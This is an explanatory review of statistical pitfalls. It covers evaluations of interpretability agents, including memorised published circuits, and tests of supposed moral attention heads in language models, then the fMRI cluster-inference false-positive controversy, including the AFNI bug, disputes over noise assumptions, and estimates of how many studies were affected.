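Researchers now also use AI agents to run interpretability experiments, and they need a way to check the agents' explanations. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 against six published circuit analyses. The agent received the list of components in each circuit, designed experiments and described what each component did. OpenAI's GPT-5 then matched each description to one in the original paper. The agent did fairly well, but a simpler system that gave Claude a fixed set of results and ran no further experiments did about as well.

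The models had also memorised some of the published answers. The researchers asked Claude, without letting it run any experiments, about the circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Claude listed the attention heads by layer and number and described their roles. GPT-5, which graded the answers, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. During the experiments, Claude had not mentioned recognising the task, and its explanations mostly didn't use the original paper's terms, so the memorisation would have been easy to miss. For some other circuits, Claude showed no sign of having memorised the paper but could guess a similar explanation from the task alone.

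To see whether Claude was also using the evidence, the researchers mixed the experimental results with scrambled versions of them. Accuracy hardly changed until the scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially. Scrambling would not have affected answers based on memory alone, so Claude must have relied on the experiments to some extent. The small change at lower levels of noise is harder to interpret, because Claude could have been drawing on memory or recovering the pattern from partly scrambled data.

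Some of the published answers were questionable too. One paper said that an attention head in the model Pythia-160M attends to the previous token (a word or part of a word). In a test on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that correctly rejected the paper's description would have lost marks.

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18 across five tasks, and the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The automated systems averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The score avoids the problem of memorised answers, but it measures only whether heads belong together, not whether their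 job is described correctly.

### Fourteen models and the word "morally"

Confirming an effect on new examples does not show that a component is specific to the concept in its label. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) investigated this problem in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They cite Kriegeskorte and colleagues on circular analysis and designed their study to avoid it.

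They first looked for attention heads that affect moral judgments. Each test used two versions of a phrase, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, followed by "is morally". They used activation patching to copy one head's output from the better version into the worse one, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards approval. They then compared each head's effect on 73 moral pairs with its effect on 32 neutral pairs, such as ones about the weather.

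In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs than on the neutral ones, even after a correction for the number of heads. The differences were real, so the correction could not remove them. The moral pairs differed from the neutral ones in wording and possible answers as well as content. To compare heads fairly, the researchers divided each head's effect on a pair by the total effect of all heads on that pair. They kept the ten heads in each model with the largest differences in the original comparison.

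These heads could be responding to morality, to any judgment of behaviour, or just to the word "morally". To distinguish these, the researchers wrote new pairs, including some about prudence, manners, aesthetics and evidence. Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing the intended categories, and the researchers used the ratings to choose which pairs to keep. The final set had 80 moral pairs, 107 about other norms and 40 purely descriptive ones. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses and analyses before running any model on the new pairs, and tested every pair with and without the word "morally".

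With the word present, the ten heads accounted for the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms. The ratio of the two shares across the 14 models was 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the heads contributed slightly less to moral judgments than to judgments about other norms, with a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96).

Testing on new moral pairs does not remove every effect of selection. Any two sets of pairs distribute their effects somewhat differently among the heads, so heads chosen on moral pairs may favour new moral pairs for reasons unrelated to morality. Liga and colleagues therefore also chose heads on the other norms, as a comparison. With "morally" in the prompt, heads chosen on half of the moral pairs favoured the other half by a factor of 1.04, and heads chosen on the other norms favoured those norms by a factor of 1.01.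 Without the word, the factors were 0.99 and 1.12. The heads chosen on moral pairs had a clear advantage only in a third format, which left out two example sentences at the start of the prompt. The factors there were 1.18 and 0.93.

In each of 14 sparse autoencoders, the researchers also found between 37 and 222 latents that separated moral from neutral prompts. These latents mostly responded to the word "morally". When "is morally" followed a descriptive phrase, such as one about a harvest, the latents were 70% to 99% as active as they were on moral phrases. They were much less active on moral phrases without "morally".

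The models did distinguish moral matters from other kinds. When asked to complete "is a matter of", they chose the same category as the annotators for 81% to 92% of prompts. In seven of eight models, removing a direction associated with moral words weakened moral judgments by 2% to 11% and affected other judgments less or not at all. The study used short English phrases and mostly measured the probability of words such as "good" and "wrong". When the models instead had to choose between two options, only about half were affected more by removing the ten heads than by removing any of 20 random sets.

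### Interventions on new prompts

Interpretability researchers can answer the charge of circular selection in a way that brain-imaging researchers usually cannot. After finding a latent through its correlation with a concept, they can switch it off on new prompts and see whether the output changes. Because the prompts are new, chance patterns in the original set cannot produce the effect.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) carried out such a test on two small Pythia models. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on 60% of the data and used another 20% to find the next word most associated with each latent. On the last 20%, they removed each latent's contribution and checked whether the model became worse at predicting that word in particular. This happened for 45% of 405 strongly associated latents, compared with 0.5% of other latents that were about as active.

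The difference between 45% and 0.5% is good evidence that the associations were not just chance, but it is less clear why more than half of the latents failed. To check the test's sensitivity, the researchers ran it on directions they had constructed to affect the chosen word. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions, so the 60% of latents that failed there probably lack specific effects. In the larger model, the constructed directions often had the wrong effect and could not be used to measure sensitivity. The researchers also activated latents where they were normally inactive, and this supported 65% of them, so some latents can fail one intervention and pass another.

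A latent's correlation with the output also does not show what would happen if the latent were switched off. Suppose two latents are always active together, but the output depends only on the second. Both have the same correlation with the output, so no amount of ordinary text can distinguish them, yet switching off the first changes nothing. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that correlations in ordinary prompts cannot determine the effect of an intervention that changes activity in a way those prompts never do.

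Gemma-2-9B, for example, assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the latent that the search ranked first barely changed that probability, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Across four models, predictions based on correlations gave the correct direction of an intervention's effect in only 17% to 35% of cases, partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong whenever there was some effect. Predictions based on the model's gradients were correct in 91% to 97% of cases.

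Intervention results need the same statistical care as correlations. Enkhbayar notes that intervening on thousands of latents creates another multiple-comparisons problem, and reporting the largest effect from that search would again be circular selection. Testing the chosen latent on new prompts solves both problems.

A successful test on new data does not show that a feature's label is right. Liga and colleagues tested their ten heads on 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a set of moral judgments written by other researchers. Removing the heads eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between the models' ratings of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, whereas removing ten random heads eliminated 1% to 3%. The heads mattered for moral judgments in new data, but the researchers needed the pairs about prudence, manners and other norms to discover that "moral heads" was the wrong name for them.

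## Cluster inference in fMRI software and its false-positive rates

A correction for multiple comparisons keeps false positives at the stated rate only if its assumptions about the noise are correct. In the papers that Vul and colleagues surveyed in 2009, researchers most often corrected by requiring clusters of a minimum size. Many accepted clusters of ten or more connected voxels, each with p below 0.005, and cited Forman and colleagues (1995) to justify this. The 2003 study of social exclusion used this rule.

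Vul and colleagues suspected that researchers had misread one of Forman's tables. The table gave false-positive probabilities for a single two-dimensional slice of 128 × 128 voxels, smoothed over 0.6 of a voxel's width. The exclusion study searched a volume of 19 × 64 × 64 voxels, smoothed over more than two voxels' width. Noise forms larger clusters when voxels can also connect across slices and when smoothing makes neighbours more alike, so it almost always passed the rule when Vul and colleagues simulated the study's scans. Even if the brain had filled only a tenth of the volume, noise would have passed in 60% of runs, and holding the familywise error rate at 5% would have required clusters of 27 voxels.

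The simulation used AlphaSim, a tool from the AFNI software package. Researchers later found that AFNI's cluster tools were themselves too lenient, so the true minimum was probably even higher.

### How large a cluster must be

In cluster inference, the analyst first chooses a cluster-defining threshold, usually p = 0.01 or p = 0.001, and discards every voxel that does not meet it. The software then groups the remaining voxels into clusters wherever they touch. *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* (Cox, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that packages define touching differently. AFNI can require voxels to share a face, which gives each voxel up to 6 neighbours. SPM also accepts a shared edge, for up to 18 neighbours, and FSL accepts a shared face, edge or corner, for up to 26.

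Finally, the analyst keeps only the clusters that are larger than noise would produce. To hold the familywise error rate at 5%, the minimum size k must satisfy

P(largest cluster in the brain ≥ k, if there is no effect) = 0.05

Cluster inference can detect weak activity that covers a wide area, which a test of single voxels would miss. But it locates effects less precisely, because a significant cluster is evidence of an effect somewhere inside it, not at every voxel.

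The standard methods in SPM, FSL and AFNI calculate k from a mathematical model of the noise, so statisticians call them parametric. AFNI simulates noise that fits the model and measures the clusters. SPM and FSL use random field theory. Suppose noise should produce m clusters above the cluster-defining threshold, containing N voxels in total. According to a formula that Friston and colleagues published in 1994, the chance that any one of them has at least k voxels is approximately

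P(size ≥ k) = exp(−βk^(2/3)), where β = (1.33 × m/N)^(2/3)

and the chance that the largest has at least k voxels is

P(largest ≥ k) = 1 − exp(−m × P(size ≥ k))

For example, take a brain of 60,000 voxels with noise that is smooth over a width of three voxels. Random field theory gives these values:

| Cluster-defining threshold | Voxels expected to pass by chance | Clusters expected by chance | Minimum size for significance |
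|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01 | 600 | 77 | 117 voxels |
| p = 0.001 | 60 | 19 | 35 voxels |

Both thresholds should produce a false positive in 5% of analyses. The more lenient one lets through larger clusters of noise, so it depends more on the model's predictions about how noise behaves over long distances.

### Three million analyses of people at rest

Researchers had mostly checked these methods on simulated noise, because scans were expensive to collect. Once research groups began sharing their data, they could use noise from real scans instead. *Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) used scans of 499 healthy people at rest: 198 in Beijing, 198 in Cambridge and 103 in Oulu, Finland.

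The researchers analysed the scans as if everyone had done a task, using four different timetables. Two alternated task and rest in blocks of 10 or 30 seconds, and the other two had events lasting one to four seconds. Nobody had done the task, so any apparent group response to it should be a false positive. They also compared random groups from the same site, where any significant difference should be a false positive too.

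The researchers tested all 192 combinations of three sites, four task timings, four smoothing widths, two kinds of test and two sample sizes (20 or 40 people). For each combination, they ran 1,000 random analyses with each of five procedures from SPM, FSL and AFNI. They did this for single voxels and for clusters defined at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, for a total of 2.88 million analyses (1,000 × 192 × 5 × 3). They also ran a permutation test for comparison.

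The target familywise error rate was 5%. Tests of single voxels met this target and were often stricter than necessary, but cluster inference usually exceeded it. Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, later summarised the published results. Most parametric tests had error rates of 15% to 40% with a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01, and 5% to 15% with a threshold of 0.001.

FSL's FLAME1 procedure did much better, with a false-positive rate often below 5%, but this was partly because the people scanned were at rest. FLAME1 estimates how much the true response varies between people, and this estimate cannot be negative. Nobody responds to an imaginary task, so the true variation is zero, and any error in the estimate makes it too large and the test too strict. When Eklund and colleagues compared groups of people who had done a real task, FLAME1's false-positive rate was about the same as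 that of FSL's simpler procedure.

The researchers also tried a version of the ten-voxel rule, requiring p below 0.001 and a cluster of at least 80 mm³, or ten voxels measuring 2 mm on each side. *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015), an earlier version of the study, reported that this produced at least one false cluster in 50% to 90% of analyses with every procedure except FLAME1. Cox and colleagues had never endorsed the rule, but they objected to the comparison because Lieberman and Cunningham had based their recommendation on voxels of 3.5 × 3.5 × 5 mm, and 80 mm³ is the volume of only 1.3 such voxels.

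The study's highest error rate, 70%, became its best-known result. It came from a single combination of data and settings: one group of 40 people from Oulu, 4 mm of smoothing, a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01 and FSL's simpler procedure. It means that 70% of those analyses contained at least one false cluster, not that 70% of the clusters researchers report are false. In *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates*, a 2017 letter to the journal, Cox, Chen and colleagues called the emphasis on the maximum alarmist and pointed out that the permutation test had itself reached 40% in the worst case. Eklund and his colleagues replied that they had wanted to show how severe the problem could be, but agreed that the figure had given too pessimistic a view.

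### Two wrong assumptions about noise

Parametric cluster inference makes two assumptions about noise that tests of single voxels do not need. One concerns spatial autocorrelation, the similarity between the noise at two voxels. The software assumed that it falls with the distance r between them along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve:

f(r) = exp(−r²/2b²)

In real scans, the correlation falls quickly at first and then much more slowly than this curve. Cox and colleagues found that adding a second term usually fitted well:

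h(r) = a × exp(−r²/2b²) + (1 − a) × exp(−r/c)

With the illustrative values a = 0.6, b = 4 mm and c = 12 mm, the correlation falls to one half at about 5.4 mm and is still 0.08 at 20 mm. A Gaussian curve that also falls to one half at 5.4 mm is below 0.0001 at 20 mm. Software that uses the Gaussian curve treats distant voxels as nearly uncorrelated, so it underestimates how often noise produces large clusters. This error matters less at a threshold of 0.001, because noise clusters are then small and depend only on correlations over short distances.

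The other assumption is that noise is equally smooth throughout the brain. Eklund and colleagues found false clusters most often in the posterior cingulate cortex, near the back of the brain's midline, and least often in white matter. The false clusters were most common where the noise was smoothest. If software requires the same minimum cluster size everywhere, it accepts too many clusters in smooth regions and too few in rough ones.

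Random field theory also relies on an approximation that is accurate only at high thresholds. Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, considered its inaccuracy at low thresholds well known and thought it explained the results at 0.01. Their rule of thumb was that a cluster with more than one peak suggests the cluster-defining threshold is too low. The approximation cannot be the only cause, because AFNI simulated noise instead of using the approximation and had similar error rates.

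### How permutation avoids the assumptions

A permutation test for clusters works like the one for single voxels, but the analyst records the size of the largest cluster after each shuffle instead of the highest test statistic. Suppose researchers compare two groups of ten people. If the groups do not differ, it makes no difference who is in which group, so the analyst can shuffle the 20 people between them thousands of times. To count as significant, a cluster in the real data must be at least as large as the size that only 5% of the recorded clusters reach.

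The permutation test shuffles whole brain maps between the two groups. The noise within each map keeps its long-range correlations and its smooth and rough regions, so the analyst does not have to describe them. In one set of comparisons, the test's minimum cluster size was about five times AFNI's, and the false-positive rates were about 30% for AFNI, 20% for SPM and 5% for the permutation test.

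A single group has no labels to shuffle, so the analyst instead reverses the sign of some people's maps, chosen at random. This is valid if the true average is zero and the errors are symmetric, because a response of +2 is then as likely as one of −2. With twenty people, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of signs. With five people, there are only 32, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03.

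A permutation test of cluster size can hold the error rate for the whole brain at 5%, but false clusters will still be more common in smooth regions if the minimum size is the same everywhere. Flandin and Friston gave other reasons to prefer parametric tests. When their assumptions hold, parametric tests are at least as powerful as permutation tests, need less computation, and give the same answer every time.

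### The programming error in AFNI

While investigating AFNI's results, Eklund and his colleagues found an error in 3dClustSim, the successor to AlphaSim. The program fills a three-dimensional grid with random numbers, smooths them, rescales them to a variance of 1, and measures the size of the resulting clusters. At the edges, it had included zeros from outside the grid in the smoothing. This made the rescaling inaccurate and the minimum cluster sizes for significance slightly too small.

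AFNI's developers fixed the error, which had gone unnoticed for 15 years, in May 2015 by simulating a larger grid and cutting off the edges. The error had a small effect, although news reports made much of it. Many also repeated a claim that the study cast doubt on 40,000 papers, which the researchers later withdrew. In an example from *Cluster failure*, fixing the error lowered the false-positive rate from 31.0% to 27.1% at a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01, and from 11.5% to 8.6% at 0.001. When Cox and colleagues repeated some of the analyses, the difference was at most about 3 to 5 percentage points at 0.01 and 1 to 2 at 0.001.

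SPM and FSL did not have the bug in AFNI's correction tool, but their false-positive rates were similar because all three packages made the same wrong assumptions about noise. The bug could still affect people who mainly used SPM or FSL. Stanford researchers complained in a commentary that more and more people were doing most of their analysis in one of those packages and then switching to AFNI's tool for the correction.

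Eklund and colleagues wrote that AFNI had "particularly high" false-positive rates, a claim its developers disputed. In one set of analyses of the Beijing scans with 8 mm of smoothing, the rates were 23% to 31% for AFNI, 13% to 20% for SPM and 14% to 18% for FSL's simpler procedure. In other sets, AFNI's rates were no higher than the others, and Eklund and colleagues accepted that their description did not hold in general.

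### Were resting scans a fair test?

The study assumed that people at rest have no activity related to an imaginary task. The neuroscientist Scott Slotnick argued that the supposed false positives reflected fluctuating activity in the default network, a set of regions that tends to be more active when people are not busy with a task.

Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017), in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data*, replied that people's thoughts could produce a group effect only if they all followed the imaginary timetable in step. This is unlikely, because four very different timetables had given similar error rates. Nichols and his colleagues had also found the long-range correlations in scans of people doing tasks, after removing the response to the task. Other researchers had found them in phantoms, the inanimate objects used to test scanners.

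Their best evidence came from task scans. They randomly divided people who had done the same task into two groups and compared the groups. False positives were as common as in the resting data. Default-network activity may be signal in a study of rest, but it is also part of the noise in a study of a task, and the software has to handle it.

Slotnick had tested his own cluster-size program on one dataset. Nichols and colleagues examined the code and found that it also assumed Gaussian autocorrelation. It did not appear to correct for the edges of the volume, so it might have a problem like the one in 3dClustSim.

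Flandin and Friston, who work at the London centre that develops SPM, accepted resting scans as test data but criticised the use of the same timetable for every person in an analysis. If something unrelated to the task, such as the scanner's signal settling at the start, changes at the same moment in everyone's scan, the average response may differ from zero, and a significant result would then be correct. They thought this especially likely for the timetable with a two-second event every eight seconds.

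Comparing two groups removes any effect that both share. Flandin and Friston repeated this comparison on the Beijing scans with a cluster-defining threshold of 0.001 and found acceptable error rates. They also used voxels close to the original 3 mm, whereas Eklund and colleagues had resampled the scans to SPM's default of 2 mm. In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) also noted that the results of random field theory depend heavily on the resampled voxel size.

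Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster Failure Revisited*, tested the criticism of the timetables. The first five images of every scan had been removed before the data were shared, so the signal settling at the start was an unlikely explanation. They designed two more realistic timetables, each with two imaginary tasks, 11 to 13 events per task and longer rests between them, and the analysis looked for a difference between the tasks. One timetable was the same for everyone, while the other varied the order and timing for each person.

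The new timetables did not lower the error rates, and giving each participant a different timetable, if anything, raised them slightly. This is strong evidence that the original timetables did not cause the high error rates. Flandin and Friston's defence of two-group comparisons at a threshold of 0.001 is less affected, because the original study had also found much lower error rates for those comparisons at that threshold.

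### Where the permutation test failed

The abstract of *Cluster failure* reports that the permutation test kept to its stated error rate. It did so when comparing two groups, but not always when testing a single group, where the Oulu scans gave the worst results. In the follow-up, the researchers tried six remedies, including reducing the influence of outliers, correcting more thoroughly for head movement and testing for both increases and decreases in activity. Some worked for certain combinations of settings, but none worked well for every setting and site.

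Maps of the false clusters from Oulu suggested another cause, because many lay close to the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein along the top of the brain. Fluctuations in the vein could match an imaginary timetable, and they appeared in the same place in many people, so their average was not zero. Reversing the signs of the maps is valid only if the average is zero. Comparing two groups avoids the problem because both groups have the same vein.

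The Oulu voxels had twice the volume of those from Beijing and 2.6 times the volume of those from Cambridge. Larger voxels are more vulnerable to noise from breathing and the heartbeat. Researchers usually correct for this noise by recording breathing and pulse during the scan and including them in the model, but the shared data had no such recordings. The researchers therefore used the program ICA FIX, which splits a scan into components and removes those that a classifier identifies as noise.

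The false-positive rate for the Beijing scans had been close to the 5% target without cleaning. The Cambridge scans reached the target after cleaning and a two-sided test. For Oulu, the researchers also had to label components from ten people by hand and retrain the classifier on them. The permutation test's false-positive rate then stayed at 5% for all three sites.

Cleaning the scans did not fix the parametric test in FSL. In 18,000 further analyses, the researchers also lowered the test's target false-positive rate from 5% to 1%. This should have reduced false positives to 20% of their previous number, but it reduced them only to 69%, so a stricter target is a poor substitute for a correct model of the noise.

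Flandin and Friston were therefore partly right about single groups. Some of the false positives were real patterns in the scans, though they came from a vein, not brain activity. But these patterns affected both kinds of test, and only the parametric tests also relied on wrong assumptions about noise. On the original Beijing scans, the permutation test controlled false positives fairly well, while every parametric method except FLAME1 produced too many, even at a threshold of 0.001.

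### Repairs and default settings

AFNI's developers replaced the Gaussian curve with the longer-tailed one. At a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01, this reduced false positives much more than fixing the programming error had. False-positive rates still exceeded 5% for tasks arranged in blocks, partly because slow fluctuations are smoother than fast ones. The developers also added a permutation test, whose false-positive rates across a range of thresholds were between 3.65% and 6.35%, the range expected from 1,000 analyses if the true rate is 5%.

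Cox and colleagues recommended the permutation test for simple comparisons between groups. For more complicated models, such as ones with missing data or several levels of random variation, they thought permutation might be too slow or difficult, and recommended the improved simulation with a threshold of 0.001 or 0.002. Eklund and colleagues were more optimistic about permutation, and cited work showing that it can handle almost any regression with independent errors.

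The developers were also working on a method that applies several cluster-defining thresholds and sets a separate minimum cluster size for each part of the brain. This gives a small, intense cluster and a large, faint one similar chances of passing. In early tests on the Beijing scans, the method kept the false-positive rate to the 5% target.

Default settings seem to have had a large influence on how many studies used the weakest method. SPM's default cluster-defining threshold was 0.001, FSL's was 0.01, and AFNI had none. Woo, Krishnan and Wager (2014), in *Cluster-extent based thresholding in fMRI analyses*, had already recommended 0.001 as the most lenient default. They counted the thresholds in papers from 2010 and 2011 that corrected by cluster size:

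| Software | Studies | p = 0.01 or more lenient | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 298 | 28 (9%) | 206 (69%) |
| FSL | 68 | 53 (78%) | 11 (16%) |
| AFNI | 57 | 18 (32%) | 13 (23%) |

Most users of SPM and FSL used the default threshold. Researchers with different needs may also prefer different packages, but it is hard to see why FSL's users would need a lower threshold so much more often.

The thresholds had not become stricter by early 2017. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) found that 72 of 270 studies with cluster inference (27%) used a threshold of 0.01 or a more lenient one, compared with 24% in the earlier papers. Researchers had probably done much of the surveyed work before *Cluster failure* appeared, so the survey provides little evidence of how they responded to it.

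### Which clusters survive a better test

To assess which results in older papers readers can still trust, Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada (2017), in a letter published with Brown and Behrmann's *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data*, used the false discovery rate, the share of reported clusters that are false. They argued that readers care more about this share than about whether a paper contains any false cluster.

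They reanalysed scans of people doing real tasks, which Eklund and colleagues had used. For each comparison between tasks, they reversed signs at random 5,000 times to estimate how large a cluster noise could produce, and gave each observed cluster a p-value. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a false discovery rate of 5%.

Nearly all the clusters that were significant under random field theory at a cluster-defining threshold of 0.001 passed this test. At a threshold of 0.01, clusters with a corrected p-value below about 0.00001 passed reliably, and the rest gave mixed results. A cluster from an older paper with a threshold of 0.01 and a corrected p-value of 0.04 therefore deserves little confidence, though the effect may still be real.

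Eklund and his co-authors found this helpful but warned against using 0.00001 as a general cutoff. The right value probably depends on the software, the scanner settings, the smoothing and the number of people scanned. They thought the only ways to check an old result were to reanalyse the scans or apply a new threshold to the full statistical map, and both require the original researchers to have shared their data.

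### The power lost to stricter control

Noble, Scheinost and Constable (2020), in *Cluster failure or power failure?*, measured how many real effects cluster inference finds when permutation keeps its false-positive rate under control. Resting scans and the dead salmon scan can't show this because they contain no real task effects to miss. The study used five tasks from the Human Connectome Project, treated the results from 480 to 493 people per task as the truth, and repeatedly drew small samples to see how much of that truth they recovered.

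On average, the corrected tests detected less than 20% of medium-sized effects (half a standard deviation). Uncorrected tests detected about three times as many. Combining evidence from many cluster-defining thresholds roughly doubled the detection rate, but also made it vary more across the brain.

These results mean that a blank area in a correctly thresholded map from a small study is weak evidence that there was no effect there. They do not justify returning to the old thresholds, because readers cannot weigh a test's findings when its stated error rate is wrong.

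Researchers can recover some statistical power by searching a smaller volume. Cox and colleagues restricted a few of their analyses to grey matter, which contains the cell bodies of neurons and most of the activity that fMRI can detect. This reduced the search from 74,397 voxels to 43,824 and the required cluster size by about 25%. This approach works only if the software aligns people's brains precisely enough that the grey-matter mask does not cut off regions of interest.

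## How many studies the cluster finding affected

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson had measured how often certain analyses produce false positives, but not how many published studies used those analyses. Yet *Cluster failure* said in its statement of significance that the results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies", and in the summer of 2016 much of the press took this as the number of studies in doubt.

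The figure was an estimate of the entire fMRI literature. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, Nichols explained that he and his co-authors had used it to convey the importance of the field. On 5 July 2016, he searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for titles and abstracts that mentioned fMRI by its short or full name, and found 42,158 papers.

For the November 2015 version, Eklund and colleagues searched only for the abbreviation "fMRI" and found about 28,000 papers. They used that number in the introduction to show how popular fMRI was, and wrote in the discussion that the results cast doubt on "countless" published studies. The final paper replaced that vague claim with a precise but wrong one by putting a count of the literature in the sentence about validity.

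### A bug and 15 years of research

Neuroskeptic, an anonymous fMRI researcher, collected some of the headlines in *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream*. Wired wrote that a bug called 15 years of research into question, ScienceAlert wrote that it "could invalidate 15 years of brain research", and Motherboard wrote that tens of thousands of studies might be flawed. Popular Science's *An Algorithmic Screwup May Have Made A Lot Of fMRI Data Invalid* said that the most common software produced false positives up to 70% of the time.

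These stories combined numbers that described different things. The programming error in AFNI's correction tool was fifteen years old, but it had only a small effect. The 40,000 papers included every kind of fMRI study and some papers with no original data. The 70% error rate was the highest for any combination of settings. A reader who combined these numbers would conclude that a bug had made most of 40,000 studies wrong, though nobody had found this.

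Neuroskeptic considered the problem very serious but objected that most brain research does not use fMRI. The finding also applied only to studies that map where activity occurs. Studies of connectivity between regions, or of patterns across many voxels, mostly use other tests.

Eklund was more careful in an interview for his university's press release, *Softwares for fMRI yield erroneous results* (2016). When the interviewer asked how many studies researchers would need to redo, he replied, "I can't answer that," adding that many of the studies were 10 to 15 years old and that the data might no longer exist.

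### Nichols's estimate

In July, Nichols called 40,000 the "one number I regret" and worked out a replacement. He started with the whole literature and multiplied it by the share of papers that met each condition for being affected:

40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,580

| Factor | What it estimates | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Papers with original fMRI data | 241 of 300 papers from 2007–2012 |
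| 0.59 | Of those, papers that corrected for multiple comparisons | The same 241 papers |
| 0.79 | Of those, papers that used cluster inference | 607 of about 765 papers from 2010–2011 |
| 0.24 | Of those, papers with a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01 or more lenient | 115 of 480 papers from 2010–2011 |

The first two factors come from Carp's 2012 survey *The secret lives of experiments*, which randomly sampled papers whose full text was freely available. The other two come from Woo, Krishnan and Wager, who examined 814 papers in seven leading journals. Nichols subtracted the approximately 6% of those papers that had not corrected for multiple comparisons, which left 765. Woo's team could determine both the software and the threshold for only 480 of the 607 papers that used cluster inference.

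Nichols rounded the result to 3,500 papers, about 9% of the whole literature or 11% of the papers with original data. Some of these papers may have used permutation tests, which avoid the faulty assumptions, but he thought this was rare. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* later found that only 6 of 270 studies from 2017 with cluster inference had used permutation.

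### How much the estimate could change

The estimate is a product, so if one factor is 20% too high, the estimate is also 20% too high. The two surveys disagree most about how many researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Carp found that 41% had not, while Woo and his co-authors found 6% in their sample from leading journals. They had also searched for papers containing the word "threshold" and excluded those with unclear methods, which probably favoured researchers who were careful about statistics.

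The table shows what happens if one factor changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Affected papers |
|---|---|
| Nichols's values | 3,580 |
| 94% of papers corrected, as in the leading journals | 5,700 |
| 53% of corrected papers used cluster inference, a figure from Carp's survey | 2,410 |
| 27% used a threshold of 0.01 or more lenient, as in 2017 | 3,980 |
| None of the 127 papers with missing details used such a threshold | 2,830 |
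| All 127 of them did | 5,950 |

The number of affected papers rises when more researchers correct their results, because only researchers who corrected could have used a faulty correction.

The 2017 survey provides a separate check, because all its figures come from the same papers. Of 388 studies that mapped activity during a task, 72 used cluster inference with a threshold of 0.01 or a more lenient one. Applying this share to the 32,000 papers with original data gives about 5,900. That is probably too high, since researchers corrected less often in earlier years and many papers with original data did not map task activity. The survey started with 1,020 search results and excluded 632, many of them for reasons such as studying animals, resting brains or connectivity. The 72 studies are 7% of the 1,020 results, and 7% of 40,000 papers is about 2,800.

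If several factors were wrong in the same direction, the true number could lie outside this range. But all these estimates are less than a sixth of 40,000.

In 2018, Eklund and colleagues repeated the calculation with a narrower search. It also required the word "brain", included only studies of humans and left out systematic reviews, which reduced the literature to about 23,000 papers. They calculated

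23,000 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 2,570

and concluded that at least 10% of fMRI studies had used the most problematic method. They had left out the factor of 0.80 for papers with original data. Including it lowers the count to about 2,060, or 9% of the 23,000. The conclusion is still correct for papers with original data, where the share is 11%.

### Severity and prevalence

Nichols had expected his estimate to be higher. He had not realised how many researchers never corrected for multiple comparisons. By the same method, their number is

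40,000 × 0.80 × 0.41 ≈ 13,100

These papers applied no correction, which is the problem the salmon scan illustrated. The cluster finding was mainly about papers whose correction failed. Nichols also noted that some of the uncorrected papers may have tested only a few regions, which would make the problem smaller. The estimate of how many papers lacked a correction is less reliable than the estimate for clusters. The number would be about 9,300 if the share was 29%, as the salmon researchers found in five journals for 2008, but only 1,900 if it was 6%, the figure from leading journals.

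The severity of a statistical error is how far it raises the false-positive rate above the stated level. Its prevalence is how many studies contain it. Nichols's factors, together with the thresholds that Woo and his co-authors recorded, divide the 32,000 papers with original data as follows:

| Analysis | Estimated papers | Chance of at least one false positive if there is no effect |
|---|---|---|
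| No correction | 13,100 | Over 50% with the common ten-voxel rule |
| Clusters, threshold of 0.01 or more lenient | 3,600 | Mostly 15% to 40% |
| Clusters, threshold of 0.005 | 2,500 | Not tested |
| Clusters, threshold of 0.001 or stricter | 8,800 | Mostly 5% to 15% |
| Other corrected methods, mostly tests of single voxels | 4,000 | 5% or less |

The first four rows add up to 28,000 papers whose methods probably had error rates above 5%, which could be used to defend the original claim. Nichols made a similar argument when he explained the mistake, saying that cluster inference was the dominant method and had some bias even at the stricter threshold. But a study with an error rate of 7% needs much less scepticism than one with a rate of 40%, and nearly half of the 28,000 papers had a problem that researchers had known about for years.

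The settings behind the 70% error rate, which included FSL and a threshold of 0.01, were rarer still. Of the 480 papers with known thresholds, 53 used FSL with a threshold of 0.01 or more lenient, which corresponds to about 1,600 papers in the whole literature. Some of those papers would have used FLAME1, the FSL procedure that usually did much better on resting scans.

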